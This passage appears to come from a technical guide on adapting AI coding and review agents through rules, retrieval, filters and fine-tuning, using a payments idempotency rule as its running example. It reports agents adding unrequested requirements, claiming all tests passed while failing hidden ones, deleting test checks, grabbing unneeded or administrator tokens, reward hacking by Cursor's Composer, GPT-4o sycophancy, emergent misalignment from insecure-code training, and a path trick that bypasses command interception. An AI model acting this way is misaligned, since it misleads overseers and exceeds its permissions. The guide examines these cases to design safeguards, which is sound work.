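B and A are two narrow tables whose product is the same size as W. The rank r is their narrow dimension, and a is a scaling factor. ByteDance used r = 128 and a = 256. At this rank, a table of 8,192 by 8,192 requires training about 2 million numbers instead of 67 million. The company can also store the correction separately and remove it to restore the original model.

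### Meta's model for fixing code

*AI-Assisted Fixes to Code Review Comments at Scale* (Maddila, Ghorbani and colleagues, 2025) describes supervised fine-tuning on pairs of review comments and the patches that address them. When a reviewer at Meta asks for a change, the model proposes a patch to make it.

The team first collected 5,000 pairs of comment and fix, leaving out changes that had failed a test, build or lint check. Two experts kept the 2,900 pairs in which the comment clearly asked for a code change and the fix made it. When one commit addressed several comments, they isolated the part that addressed the comment in the pair. Contractors expanded the set to 18,000 pairs over 14 weeks. A smaller model trained on their labels then selected another 46,000 pairs in less than a day. Its precision was 88%, so about 5,500 of those pairs probably did not meet the contractors' standard.

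Maddila and colleagues compared GPT-4o with two versions of a Llama model with 70 billion parameters:

| Model | Patch identical to the engineer's (206 cases) | Applied, as a share of comments asking for a code change | Applied, as a share of patches shown |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 59.2% | 10.5% | 21.3% |
| Llama with 2,900 pairs | 63.1% | 16.1% | 27.6% |
| Llama with 64,000 pairs | 68.0% | 19.8% | 28.7% |

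The offline test was strict because a patch with a different variable name counted as a failure. It was also small, so the 10-case difference between the two Llama versions could be chance.

The production figures come from far more comments, but Meta introduced the models one after another instead of assigning them at random. The first Llama version ran from mid-December to mid-January, when people may have been doing different work. Meta showed a patch for about 50% of comments with GPT-4o, 59% with the first Llama version and 69% with the second, calculated by dividing the share of comments whose patch was applied by the share of shown patches that were applied. Meta showed a patch if it passed the automatic checks or a reviewer approved it. Training on the larger dataset therefore seems to have produced more patches fit to show, while code authors applied a similar share of the ones they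 saw.

The improvement over GPT-4o can't be attributed entirely to the review pairs, because Meta had first trained the Llama model on its internal code, and the second version could also process eight times as much text as the first. GPT-4o dates from 2024, so the results don't show that training would still outperform a current general model.

One example suggests that training is most useful when a model has to know thousands of internal functions, whereas a written rule could correct a single function name. When asked to check whether a dictionary contained a key, GPT-4o used an outdated PHP function, while both Llama versions used the equivalent in Hack, a language that Meta's engineers use. The second Llama version also shortened the code with Hack's operator for missing values.

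### The trial that found an effect on reviewers

Meta also ran two randomised trials to check whether AI patches, which were meant to save authors time, slowed down code review. Both compared GPT-4o's patches with no patches, so they didn't test the fine-tuned models. In the first trial, pull requests with AI patches spent 5.5% longer in review (p = 0.029), and reviewers spent 6.7% longer looking at them (p < 0.001). Engineers said they felt obliged to check the patch before they approved the change.

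In the second trial, Meta hid the patches from reviewers unless they chose to open them. Viewing time was 1.2% higher than without patches, which wasn't a statistically significant difference (p = 0.66). Maddila and colleagues conclude that the new design was safe. But a 1.2% increase with that p-value is compatible with anything from a 4% decrease to a 7% increase, so the trial can't rule out an effect as large as the one in the first trial. Authors accepted patches at a similar rate in both trials, which is a good reason to keep the new design anyway.

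Before it trains a model to answer its reviewers, the payments company should also measure how much of the day its most experienced engineers spend checking patches. That share could grow even as the resolution rate rises.

### Preference training on accepted and rejected code

Supervised fine-tuning uses only the corrected code. Preference training also uses the version that the reviewer rejected. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, introduced the common method, known as DPO. For one pair, the loss is

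L = −log σ(β × [log(π_θ(y_w | x) / π_ref(y_w | x)) − log(π_θ(y_l | x) / π_ref(y_l | x))])

In the running example, the symbols mean the following:

| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| x | The task of adding retries to card payments, with the existing code |
| y_w | The accepted version, with the key above the loop |
| y_l | The rejected version, with the key inside the loop |
| π_θ(y given x) | The probability that the model in training gives to version y |
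| π_ref(y given x) | The probability that a frozen copy of the original model gives to version y |
| β | A number that controls how strongly training holds the model to the original (unrelated to the β in F-beta) |
| σ(z) | 1 / (1 + e^(−z)), which turns any number z into a value between 0 and 1 |

The two models start out identical, so both ratios are 1, their logarithms are 0, and the loss is −log(0.5), or 0.69. Suppose training makes the accepted version twice as likely as before and the rejected version a quarter as likely. The difference in the square brackets is then log(2) − log(0.25), or 2.08. With β = 0.1, the loss falls to 0.59. With β = 0.5, it falls to 0.30, which leaves less to gain from further change, so a larger β tends to keep the model closer to the original.

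The loss can fall even as the model becomes less likely to write the accepted code, as long as the likelihood of the rejected code falls by a larger factor. For example, if the accepted version became half as likely and the rejected version one-sixteenth as likely, the difference in the formula would again be 2.08 and the loss would be the same. The company should test how often the trained model puts the key in the right place, because the loss doesn't measure this.

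The two versions in the pair should also differ as little as possible apart from the key. If the accepted version also has better comments, DPO rewards those too.

Most review records contain one verdict on one piece of code, without a rejected alternative for the same task. *Function-Level Execution Feedback for Code Preference Optimization* (2026) describes KTO, a method that needs only a label of desirable or undesirable for each output, so it fits such records better than methods that need pairs. A company can also create the missing alternatives. Wong, Bhandari and colleagues did this for a reviewing agent at Meta (*A Note on Code Quality Score*, 2025). They first fine-tuned a Llama model on about 5,000 reviewed changes, then had it write ten reviews of each. Developers were unwilling to compare pairs of reviews, so a language model scored each finding from 0 to 10. The researchers then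 paired findings on the same subject whose scores differed enough, which produced 8,400 pairs for DPO.

More than 5,000 engineers at Meta have access to the resulting system, and they rate about 60% of its output helpful. But the preferences in the pairs come from a model's scores. Wong and colleagues had trained that model on feedback from developers, so its scores match developers' preferences only as well as that training worked.

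DPO may suit style standards that are hard to put into words. *Mellum* (2025) reports that a JetBrains code completion model still wrote verbose code after supervised fine-tuning, and that DPO made its output more compact and readable. Here too, a language model chose the better examples.

### Reinforcement learning and the KL penalty

In reinforcement learning, the model attempts a task, a program or another model scores the attempt, and training makes high-scoring attempts more likely. To stop the model from changing too much, developers usually subtract a penalty for its distance from the original. The quantity to maximise is

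average of r(x, y) − β × D_KL(π_θ ‖ π_ref)

The reward r(x, y) is the score for output y on task x, and the average is over the model's own outputs. D_KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far the trained model's probabilities have moved from the original's:

D_KL(π_θ ‖ π_ref) = Σ π_θ(y | x) × log(π_θ(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)), summed over all possible outputs y

The exact solution shows what the penalty does. The best model gives each output the probability

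π*(y | x) = π_ref(y | x) × exp(r(x, y) / β) / Z(x)

where Z(x) is the number that makes the probabilities add up to 1. Suppose the original coding agent puts the key above the loop in 30% of its attempts and inside it in the other 70%, and that the rewards are 1 and 0. With β = 1, the share of correct attempts rises to 54%. With β = 0.5, it rises to 76%, and with β = 0.1, to more than 99.9%. Actual training only approximates this solution, but the trade-off is the same, and a heavy penalty preserves old mistakes along with everything else.

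Rafailov and colleagues derived the DPO loss from this solution by expressing the reward in terms of the probabilities. *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) explains that DPO therefore includes the same penalty through the frozen copy π_ref, without calculating it separately.

The penalty limits how much the model's behaviour changes, on average, on the training tasks. It can't correct a bad reward, and training can still change behaviour on other tasks. *Reward Engineering for Software Tasks* (2026) recommends basing the reward on running the code wherever a test exists. The payments company has such a test for PAY-07. It could add a small reward for readable code, but only for attempts that pass the test, because otherwise the agent could be rewarded for readable code that charges a customer twice. Posterior-GRPO applies the same condition when it rewards the quality of a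 model's reasoning.

A review comment has no test of this kind. *CodeReviewBench* (2026) warns that a poor measure of review quality also corrupts the training of models that write code, because that training relies on judgements about code. It proposes measuring quality by developers' responses instead, which it argues are hard to manipulate because somebody would have to change how real developers behave. That may be true for a public benchmark, but a reviewing agent trained on those responses can get a higher reward by commenting on spelling and not on concurrency, without any developer behaving differently. A company that keeps training on live responses, as Cursor does, has to guard against this in every round.

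### What happened when Google's standards changed

*AI-Assisted Assessment of Coding Practices in Modern Code Review* (Vijayvergiya, Lamblin and colleagues, 2024) describes AutoCommenter, a reviewing model that Google gave to all its developers in October 2023, before most of the work in this section. Its training data included about 800,000 examples from comments in which a reviewer had linked to a document on good practice. The model took a file of up to around 200 lines and predicted which line broke a guideline and which document to link to.

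Within days of the release to about 3,000 volunteers, many of them complained about comments on Python imports. The guideline had changed in early 2022, but the model had learned the previous version from older review comments. Retraining would have meant rebuilding the data, then training, testing and releasing a new model, so Google instead added a filter that blocked the outdated comments immediately. Later, a panel of developers identified 17 documents that produced comments not worth acting on. Blocking those would have raised the share of positive ratings in past feedback from 54% to 66%, also without retraining the model.

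Google's randomised test on about half its developers found no significant change in how long reviews took or how many rounds they needed, though developers wrote code slightly faster. Vijayvergiya and colleagues estimate that developers resolved about 40% of the model's comments. They based this on how often the model no longer made the same comment on the final code, and on a manual check of 40 such cases.

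ByteDance and Meta went further by training models to explain a problem in their own words, and both kept a filter. By 2026, attention had moved to agents that can open files outside the diff. OpenAI's reviewer combines dedicated training with access to the repository, so Li and colleagues' argument that a model trained for review still can't consult the repository applies only to models that receive just the diff. Their tests give better evidence that the surrounding system matters. With the same weights, Claude 4.6 Opus had an F1 score of 25.1% inside OpenCodeReview and 11.6% inside Claude Code.

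### Choosing among rules, retrieval, a filter and weights

If its engineers can state the standard in a few lines, the payments company should start by writing a rule. One review comment is enough basis for the rule if the team agrees with it. Writing the rule takes less than an hour, and anyone can read or delete it.

If a standard depends on judgement, the company should search its review history for similar cases. Retrieval is worth building only if the search often finds one, and at Atlassian it seldom did. With retrieval, changing a standard means finding and removing the old examples, which takes longer than editing a rule but much less time than retraining.

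A trained filter makes sense when the agent already raises the right problems but also posts many comments that nobody wants. It is easy to switch off but hard to interpret. Training it requires many labelled outcomes. If the company's agent posts two comments on each of 100 pull requests a week, it will take about a year to collect the 10,000 that Atlassian started with. Until then, the company can set a threshold for each rule by hand.

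Training the weights should come last. It suits failures that are frequent and similar, continue despite good instructions, and involve standards that will probably outlast the next model. The 2,900 pairs in Meta's first version are a reasonable minimum to plan for. Seven contractors on average needed 14 weeks to add about 15,000 pairs. That is roughly 15 minutes per pair if they worked full time, so 3,000 pairs would take about 750 hours. The company would also have to pay for the training and the tests, and repeat both when it changes base models. It needs a supplier that allows fine-tuning, or a model it can run itself. Wong and colleagues couldn't use commercial models as judges for training because the licences didn't allow it.

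Applied to the company's own problems, the choices might be:

| Problem | Choice | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| New idempotency keys on retries | Rule and test | Easy to state, rare in the records, and expensive to get wrong |
| Waits between retries | Rule | The standard has changed once, and most old comments support the previous one |
| Messages about failed payments | Retrieval | Past examples show the standard better than a definition would |
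| Too many trivial review comments | Filter | The agent finds the serious problems too, and every comment produces a label |
| Constant misuse of a large in-house programming language | Weights | Thousands of stable conventions are too many for an instruction file |

If the company does train a model, PAY-07 should still stay in the instruction file, because the next base model won't have learned it.

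## Setting the scope of a change

A rule that suits the code it came from can cause failures in other code. *Markdown Is Not a Firewall* reports an experiment with a rule much like PAY-07. Four coding agents worked on small projects for payments, claims, scheduling and access control. Their rules file said that any code handling a repeatable request, such as a payment call, must require an idempotency key from the caller. Three of the agents passed about as many hidden tests with the file as without it. The pass rate of OpenAI's Codex CLI fell from 99.0% to 67.7%, because it also required idempotency keys for requests where the task hadn't mentioned them, such as creating an API key. It did worst on four projects that had nothing to do with payments.

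The file allowed this reading. One line required agents to implement exactly what each task asked, but another required them to choose the strictest reading of anything ambiguous. Each agent attempted each project only once, so nobody knows how often Codex CLI would make the same choice. Still, a company's own file could easily be just as ambiguous, and the payments company should decide where PAY-07 stops applying rather than leave that decision to an agent.

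### A specification for the idempotency-key rule

A change specification is a short document that sets out what an adaptation may affect. The company should write it before changing anything, because afterwards it is tempting to call whatever the agent does intended. For PAY-07, it could look like this:

| Item | Specification |
|---|---|
| Change | Add PAY-07 to the instruction files of the coding agent and the reviewing agent |
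| Repositories | Payments service, subscriptions service and mobile app |
| Paths | `src/payments/` in each repository, and any other code there that calls the payment provider |
| Tasks | Writing, changing or reviewing code that sends charges, refunds or renewals |
| May change | Where the code creates and stores idempotency keys, and review comments about this |
| Must stay the same | What the company's own services require from callers; amounts; the number and timing of retries; how often the reviewing agent finds other faults; both agents' permissions |
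| Duration | Until 31 May 2027, when the owner renews, narrows or removes the rule |
| Owner | Payments team, through one named engineer |

The entry on what callers must send would have ruled out Codex CLI's mistake. PAY-07 is about keys that the company's code sends to the payment provider, so it gives an agent no reason to demand keys from anyone else. People easily forget to list what must stay the same, but without that list a tester would know to check only that the keys are in the right place.

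When a rule reaches its end date, its owner should decide whether to keep it. If the owner of PAY-07 doesn't respond, the rule should stay in force and the reminder should go to someone more senior, because double charges could return if the rule lapsed unnoticed. If the owner of a preference about variable names doesn't respond, it is better to remove the preference by default.

Specifications are most useful for rules that people write straight after a mistake. In *Rule Taxonomy and Evolution in AI IDEs* (Cai, Li and colleagues, 2026), 78% of the 99 developers surveyed said they changed rules to correct AI errors. They typically added a new prohibition instead of editing an existing rule. A prohibition written in annoyance about one file can easily apply to the whole repository.

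### What feedback may not change

Reviewers' feedback can safely change how an agent names things, organises files or lays out tests, since at worst somebody will dislike the result. It shouldn't change the agent's permissions, its security checks, the honesty of its test reports or the process for approving its work, because people in a hurry reward the wrong behaviour in these areas. For example, they may merge a pull request sooner if the agent writes "all tests pass" than if it lists three failures, and an agent that learns from merges could learn to leave out the failures.

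An agent's report can mislead even when every statement in it is true. In 11 of its 36 steps with the rules file, Codex CLI reported that the task was complete and all tests passed, although it had failed more than half of the hidden tests. The tests it mentioned passed, but they included tests it had written for the requirement it had added. The company should run the tests itself and show reviewers the results.

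If the agent can edit the file that contains a limit, one careless merge can weaken the limit in every later session. Tests are vulnerable too. The agents in the experiment edited test files in 445 of 504 steps, which is unsurprising because the tasks called for new tests. But they also removed 101 lines of existing checks. Some of those removals may have been justified, but an agent shouldn't make that decision about the test for double charges. The company can keep its limits in places the agent has no permission to change:

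| Limit | Where to keep it |
|---|---|
| Permissions | The agent's access token and the settings of the environment it runs in |
| Security checks | A separate repository that the agent can't write to |
| Reports of test results | A test run that the platform starts and whose result it posts |
| Approval process | The platform's merge settings, which only administrators can edit |

A written rule can still reduce the number of times an agent runs into these limits. In the same experiment, the agent OpenCode, running a DeepSeek model, found an access token that its task didn't need. Without the rules file, it used the token in all five runs. With a rule against using such tokens, no such token reached the service in five runs, although in one the agent tried an administrator's token from a backup file and a gate, a simple program between the agent and the service, blocked the request. Agents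 attempted something forbidden in 5 of 90 steps behind the gate, and it stopped them every time. These numbers are too small to measure the rule's effect. The gate blocks only requests that somebody thought to list in advance.

### Which rule wins

The payments company may have rules for the whole organisation, for a team and for a repository. When preferences conflict, the most local rule should take precedence, because the people who work on the code know it best. If the organisation prefers one testing library and the website repository uses another, the agent should use the repository's library. When limits conflict, the broadest rule should take precedence. A repository's rule about logging full requests for debugging mustn't override the organisation's ban on card numbers in logs, though the repository may add a stricter rule. Each rule therefore needs a label, either "preference" or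 "limit".

OpenCodeReview, the reviewing agent by Li and colleagues, ranks rules in a fixed order. Rules supplied for a single review come first, followed by the project's rules, the user's personal rules and the built-in ones. This suits preferences, but it would let anyone who starts a review override a security rule. The order also has no level for an organisation's rules.

By default, a project's rule in OpenCodeReview replaces the built-in rule for the files it matches. If the company added a rule for `src/payments/` that contained only PAY-07, the agent would lose its built-in checklist, including any security checks, for the company's most sensitive code. OpenCodeReview can instead combine the two rules, which suits PAY-07 better, but the model then has to resolve any contradictions between them.

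OpenCodeReview also uses these rules to decide which files to review. Other agents often choose what to look at, and their choice can differ between runs. OpenCodeReview matches each file's path against a list of patterns, selects the rule, and starts a separate agent for the file. That agent receives the file's diff, the rule and a list of the other changed files. OpenCodeReview therefore reviews the same files against the same criteria each time it runs on a given pull request, although the model's comments may still vary.

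The company would have to watch for two gaps. OpenCodeReview skips a file if its diff would fill more than 80% of the model's input, so a complete rewrite of the payment code might get no automatic review. The program should alert a person when this happens. Each agent also comments only on its own file, but one file may create the idempotency key while another contains the retry loop. The agent can open the other file, but it must first infer that the two may be connected. Li and colleagues compared OpenCodeReview as a whole with other products, so their results don't show how much the fixed assignment contributes.

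### How a local rule spreads

Suppose PAY-07 works well in three repositories, and someone copies it into the instructions for all 40. If each of the other 37 has ten pull requests a week and the reviewing agent misapplies the rule to 2% of them, it will post about seven needless comments a week. Hardly any of those repositories contain code that sends payments, so the wider scope prevents few mistakes.

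Copying can also remove the words that limited a rule. *ContextCov* (Sharma, 2026) gives the example of "Use pytest" under the headings "Backend" and "Testing". Copying only that line into a shared file applies it to code it wasn't meant for. A rule should therefore include its scope, as PAY-07 does. Atlassian limited its search for past reviews to one repository partly because other repositories use different names and frameworks.

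Before the company promotes a rule, each receiving team should find the problem in its own code and name an owner. Agents may follow the rule simply because it is in their instructions, so compliance after the promotion isn't evidence that the rule belongs in those teams' repositories.

### Asking and enforcing

An agent may not follow a rule even when it is in the instruction file. Cai and colleagues assessed 160 rule changes in open-source projects and found that average compliance rose from 49% before the change to only 72% afterwards. Some of that rise may come from developers correcting the code when they wrote the rule. They also cite research by McMillan in which agents became less likely to follow rules as they generated more code in a session.

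Sharma's ContextCov turns instructions into checks that run outside the model. It splits the instruction file into individual rules and keeps the headings above each one. A language model rewrites each rule so that it makes sense alone, and a coding agent writes a program to check it. Some checks intercept commands, so an agent that tries to run a forbidden build command gets an error message. Others search the code for forbidden patterns or for links between parts of the system that should stay separate. If a rule requires judgement, another model examines the change, but it can only issue a warning. People can read and edit the checks before using them.

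Sharma tested ContextCov on 300 programming tasks from 12 Python projects, with GPT-5.2 as the coding model. The agent had up to five rounds to correct its work using feedback from ContextCov or from a critic, a second language model that compared the work with the instructions.

| Setting | Final changes without violations | Tasks solved |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction file only | 67.0% | 53.0% |
| Instruction file and critic | 50.3% | 52.3% |
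| Instruction file and ContextCov | 88.3% | 57.3% |

The improvement from 67.0% to 88.3% is large, but it was measured with ContextCov's own checks. The agent that reached 88.3% could keep correcting its work until they passed, while the agent with only the instruction file never saw them. When people examined 384 violations that the checks had flagged in existing code, they also found that about 17% weren't real. A language model had written the instruction files from the projects' documentation, so the results may differ for files that developers write themselves.

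The critic's 50.3% is doubtful because Sharma reports the same figures for the critic's results, 151 clean changes out of 300 and an average of 1.01 violations, whether ContextCov's checks or the critic judged them. Two different measurements are unlikely to agree so precisely, so Sharma may have reported the critic's verdict in both places. The experiment is therefore weak evidence that feedback from a language model makes compliance worse.

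The higher share of solved tasks suggests that the checks at least didn't make the agent worse at solving them. ContextCov's agent solved 22 tasks that the agent with only the instruction file failed, and failed 9 that the other solved (p = 0.031). Sharma made three such comparisons without correcting for multiple comparisons, and the usual correction would make the difference non-significant. ContextCov's agent also took longer, about seven minutes per task instead of five and a half.

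Enforcement makes a badly scoped rule more harmful. Three of the four agents in the idempotency experiment avoided the mistake because they didn't apply the ambiguous line to every request. A check that blocked all requests without a key would have forced the mistake on all four. ContextCov deliberately interprets ambiguous rules strictly, so "Use pnpm" blocks three other package managers throughout the repository. Sharma argues that this pushes people to write clearer rules. Strict interpretation may be acceptable for package managers, but the payments company should run a new check as a warning first, and let it block changes only after engineers have examined what it flags.

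Sharma also suggests that an agent that runs into a bad rule could propose a correction to the instruction file. This is useful for preferences, but proposals to change limits should go to a person, and the check should stay in force in the meantime. Sharma acknowledges that ContextCov isn't a security barrier. It intercepts a command by putting a substitute program earlier in the list of directories the system searches for commands, and an agent can avoid the substitute by giving the real program's full path.

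For PAY-07, a check of the code's text could find a key that the code creates inside a loop, but couldn't easily determine whether a saved key survives a crash. The test that discards the first reply and counts the charges comes closer to what the company wants, but it needs a second version that restarts the app between attempts.

### Separate adapters for each repository

Fine-tuned weights have no list of paths to which they apply, but the company can use LoRA to limit a change to one repository by training a separate correction, known as an adapter, for each. For example, the system loads the payments adapter only for tasks in the payments repository, so an unwanted habit learned from the payments data can't affect work on the website. However, each adapter learns from only one repository's history, which may be too short. Someone also has to decide which adapter to load for a task that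 spans two repositories.

A separate adapter limits where the training has an effect, but while the payments adapter is loaded, it influences every answer, including what the agent reports about its tests. Making the adapter smaller doesn't solve this. *Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment* (2026) cites work by Turner and colleagues in which a rank-1 adapter was enough to make a model misbehave broadly. For a table of 8,192 by 8,192 weights, such an adapter has only 16,384 numbers, compared with about 2 million at the rank ByteDance used.

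### When narrow training has broad effects

In 2025, Betley and colleagues found that training a model on one bad habit can change its behaviour in unrelated areas, an effect they called emergent misalignment. They fine-tuned models to answer ordinary Python requests with insecure code, without warning the user. The models then praised Nazis, lied about facts and gave dangerous medical advice in conversations that had nothing to do with code (recounted in Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026, *Conditional misalignment*).

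The data contained 6,000 insecure answers, with no comments or variable names that gave the flaws away. Kaczér, Jørgenvåg and colleagues (2025), in *In-Training Defenses Against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models*, repeated the experiment on a small model, Qwen2.5-7B, and added data sets of subtly harmful legal, medical and security advice. A language model scored the answers to general questions, and an answer counted as misaligned if it was coherent but clearly harmful or hostile. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) tested a larger Llama model with risky financial advice.

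| Model | Training data | Misaligned answers to general questions |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | None | 0.08% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Secure code | 1.34% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Insecure code | 4.01% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Harmful legal advice | 25.29% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | None | 0.0% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | Risky financial advice | 40.7% |

The Qwen figures come from single training runs, so the increase with secure code may not be reliable. Training on that code also raised the share of incoherent answers from about 1% to 11%, which would be a more ordinary reason to test a fine-tuned model on other work.

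One explanation is that training produces a generally harmful model more easily than one that is harmful only in code. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (2026) cites evidence for this from Soligo and colleagues. According to Kaczér and colleagues, the general change needs a smaller adjustment to the weights and is more stable. If this explanation is right, a company can't confine the effects of training just by restricting the data to one subject.

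Every answer in the insecure-code data has a hidden flaw that the user didn't ask for. With review data, the model normally learns to produce the corrected version, and the flaws that reviewers missed are scattered mistakes. According to *Follow the Gradient* (2026), the original experiment found no broad misalignment after training on secure code, or on insecure code that users had requested for teaching.

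*How Much of Your Data Can Suck?* (Ouyang, T and Jin, 2025) is the closest test of ordinary faulty code. They fine-tuned GPT-4o on mixtures in which 10% to 90% of the code was correct, and found no effect on its moral behaviour. The paper is not a strong source, because it calls the effect of 10% to 25% incorrect data insignificant in one place and dramatic in another. It also relied on the standard questions, which can miss the problem.

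Dubiński and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 on mixtures of insecure code and harmless conversations. With up to 90% insecure code in the mixture, fewer than 0.4% of GPT-4o's answers to the standard questions were misaligned. But when the models were instructed to answer with a Python string, 22.3% of GPT-4o's answers and 31.2% of GPT-4.1's were misaligned, with only 20% insecure code in the training data. Some misalignment remained even with 5% insecure code. Training the models on 10,000 harmless conversations afterwards didn't remove the misalignment either. GPT-4.1 also gave misaligned answers after training on the teaching examples if the new prompts resembled them.

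This matters more for a coding agent than for a chatbot, because a coding agent works with code-like prompts all day. Five percent of 3,000 training pairs is 150 examples. The payments company is unlikely to have that many deliberately insecure examples, but a badly written script could produce them by swapping the rejected and accepted versions of security fixes. The company should check that the two versions in every such pair are labelled correctly, and exclude code that it later had to fix for security reasons.

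Harmless data can also have unexpected effects. *Innocuous-Seeming Data, Latent Ideology* (2026) describes work in which training on outdated bird names shifted the identity a model adopted. However, it cites an argument by Minder and colleagues that purely narrow data is an unrealistic substitute for full training. The models in the main experiments are older than those a company would use now, so the rates may not apply to newer models.

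Kaczér and colleagues compared ways to prevent the effect during training. With the insecure code, a KL penalty cut misaligned answers from 4.01% to 0.38%. But it stopped the model from learning a harmless task in which arithmetic symbols had new meanings, which could be a problem for a company whose conventions differ from common practice. The penalty did no harm in a more realistic test, answering questions in Faroese. The best overall method added 5% general examples to the training data, chosen because misaligned models predicted them unusually poorly. It reduced misaligned answers to 0.30% and still let the model learn other tasks.

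Standard questions may not reveal the problem when the data is mixed, so the company should also put general questions inside coding prompts and compare the answers with the adapter on and off.

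## How repeated feedback moves an agent away from the intended standard

A company can check the scope of every change to an agent and still end up with an agent it would not have approved. Suppose the payments company updates its reviewing agent each month from the latest feedback. Each version differs little from the one before and passes the same tests. After a year, the twelve small changes may have added up to a large one without anybody comparing the agent with the original standard. Feedback that keeps differing from what the company wants in the same direction is enough to cause this drift, even without an attacker or a faulty model.

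### How security comments disappear

Suppose half of the agent's comments are about style, 40% about logic and 10% about security. Authors act on 60% of the style comments, 45% of the logic comments and 30% of the security comments, so the overall resolution rate is 51%. The company wants a higher rate, so after each round it gives more room to the categories that authors act on:

new share = old share × the category's resolution rate / the overall resolution rate

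After the first round, the share of security comments is 10% × 30 / 51, or 5.9%. Three rounds produce these results:

| Round | Style | Logic | Security | Overall resolution rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 50.0% | 40.0% | 10.0% | 51.0% |
| 1 | 58.8% | 35.3% | 5.9% | 52.9% |
| 2 | 66.7% | 30.0% | 3.3% | 54.5% |
| 3 | 73.4% | 24.8% | 1.8% | 55.7% |

A dashboard would show three improvements in a row, yet authors respond to each category of comment just as they did at the start. If the agent posts 1,000 comments per round, authors now act on 557 of them instead of 510, but security fixes have fallen from 30 to 5 or 6, and logic fixes from 180 to 111.

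Security comments halve relative to style comments in every round because their resolution rate is half as high. Real rates would change over time. Authors might tire of so many style comments and ignore more of them, which would slow the shift. They might also take security warnings less seriously once they rarely see any, which would speed it up. The gap in resolution rates is realistic, though, since ByteDance's developers acted on spelling comments far more often than on concurrency warnings.

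The company can weaken this incentive by multiplying each resolution rate by the estimated value of a fix. Security would then grow relative to style if a security fix were valued at more than twice as much as a style fix. Someone has to choose those values, because the resolution rate doesn't measure them.

### Cursor's five-hour training cycle

Cursor uses feedback of this kind from real users, as well as simulation, to train the weights of its coding model, Composer. Jackson, Trapani and colleagues explain in *Improving Composer through real-time RL* that developers usually train coding models in simulated environments. These can reproduce the computer quite well, but the person using it is much harder to simulate.

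In each cycle, software records how users respond to the current checkpoint, a saved version of the model. Cursor collects billions of tokens from these interactions and turns them into rewards. It then adjusts the model's weights and tests the new version on its own benchmarks. If the tests show no significant regression, Cursor releases the new checkpoint and the cycle repeats.

The whole process takes about five hours, so Cursor could make more than 1,700 versions a year. At that speed, almost all the feedback is about the version that Cursor is about to change. Jackson and colleagues expect older feedback to carry a greater risk of pushing a behaviour past the point where it helps. But people can't study a new version closely every five hours, so they depend on automatic tests and charts to notice a problem.

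In A/B tests of Composer 1.5, the agent's edits stayed in the code 2.28% more often. Dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13%, and the delay before responses by 10.3%. Jackson and colleagues give no sample sizes or margins of error. The changes are in the right direction, but a faulty edit can stay in the code because nobody has noticed the fault.

Composer also learned two ways to increase its reward without doing better work, which researchers call reward hacking. The first involved tool calls, the instructions a model gives to open a file or run a command. Cursor originally discarded any training example with an invalid tool call, so Composer learned to make invalid calls on tasks it was likely to fail and avoided the penalty for failing. Cursor fixed this by including invalid calls as negative examples. The payments company could create the same loophole by excluding abandoned pull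 requests from its training data, because a coding agent would then receive no penalty for submitting changes that people abandon.

The second hack was harder to recognise because it resembled good behaviour. Part of Composer's reward came from the edits it made, and it learned to ask clarifying questions instead of making risky edits. In a simplified version, an accepted edit earns 1 point, a rejected edit loses 1, and a question earns 0. An edit with a 40% chance of acceptance then has an expected reward of −0.2, so the model does better by asking. Asking is useful when a request is ambiguous, but it also scores better when the request is clear and the work is difficult. Cursor noticed through its monitoring that Composer was editing less and less, and changed the reward to stop the decline.

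Jackson and colleagues argue that real users are less forgiving than a simulation, so each attempted hack serves as a bug report. This works for hacks that annoy users or show up on a chart, but not for faults that take longer to appear than the feedback does. Composer usually receives feedback within an hour of suggesting an edit. Code that creates a new idempotency key inside the retry loop will normally work perfectly during that hour, so it can earn the same reward as correct code. A customer who is charged twice because of it may not complain until weeks later.

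Cursor is also exploring versions of Composer for particular organisations. These could learn a company's own habits, but one company supplies far less feedback than all of Cursor's users, and the training signal is already noisy enough to need large batches. A few enthusiastic users could also influence the result much more.

### GPT-4o and the thumbs-up

OpenAI had a similar problem in April 2025 with an update to GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT. Users seemed to like the update, but *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (OpenAI, 2025) describes how the model began to flatter them, validate their doubts, fuel their anger and encourage impulsive actions. Researchers call this tendency to please users sycophancy.

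The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial on their own. One added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI's early assessment was that the changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had limited sycophancy. The company noted that users' ratings can favour agreeable answers, and that ChatGPT's memory of a user sometimes made the problem worse. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, published a few days earlier, says the company had focused too much on short-term feedback.

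OpenAI tested the update before releasing it. Offline evaluations generally looked good, and the small group of users who tried the model seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy and went ahead because of the positive results. It started the release on Thursday 24 April. By Sunday the problem was clear, and OpenAI changed the model's instructions that night. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

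The A/B test was a weak safeguard because it depended partly on the same signal as the new reward. OpenAI had trained the model to get more approval from users and then used their approval as evidence that the training had worked. A company would repeat this mistake if it trained a reviewing agent on the resolution rate and then judged the new version by the same rate.

This was a single update rather than months of automatic ones, and OpenAI couldn't separate the effect of the ratings from that of the other changes. But a reviewing agent could easily learn the same habit. Suppose it warns that the code creates a new key on every retry, and the code's author wrongly objects. The author may give the agent a thumbs-up if it apologises and withdraws the warning, but may leave no rating if it explains why the warning is right, because the author then has more work to do.

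### Agents that learn from their own records

Users supplied the feedback at Cursor and OpenAI. At the payments company, a growing share of the feedback may come from the coding agent's responses to review comments.

In the earlier example of label noise, the coding agent acted on wrong comments almost as readily as on right ones, so each acceptance multiplied the odds that a comment was right by only 1.06. About 54 independent acceptances by the agent would provide as much evidence as three by people. But the agent's acceptances wouldn't be independent, because the same model with the same instructions tends to repeat its mistakes. A program that counts every acceptance equally could treat a bad rule as certain within a week.

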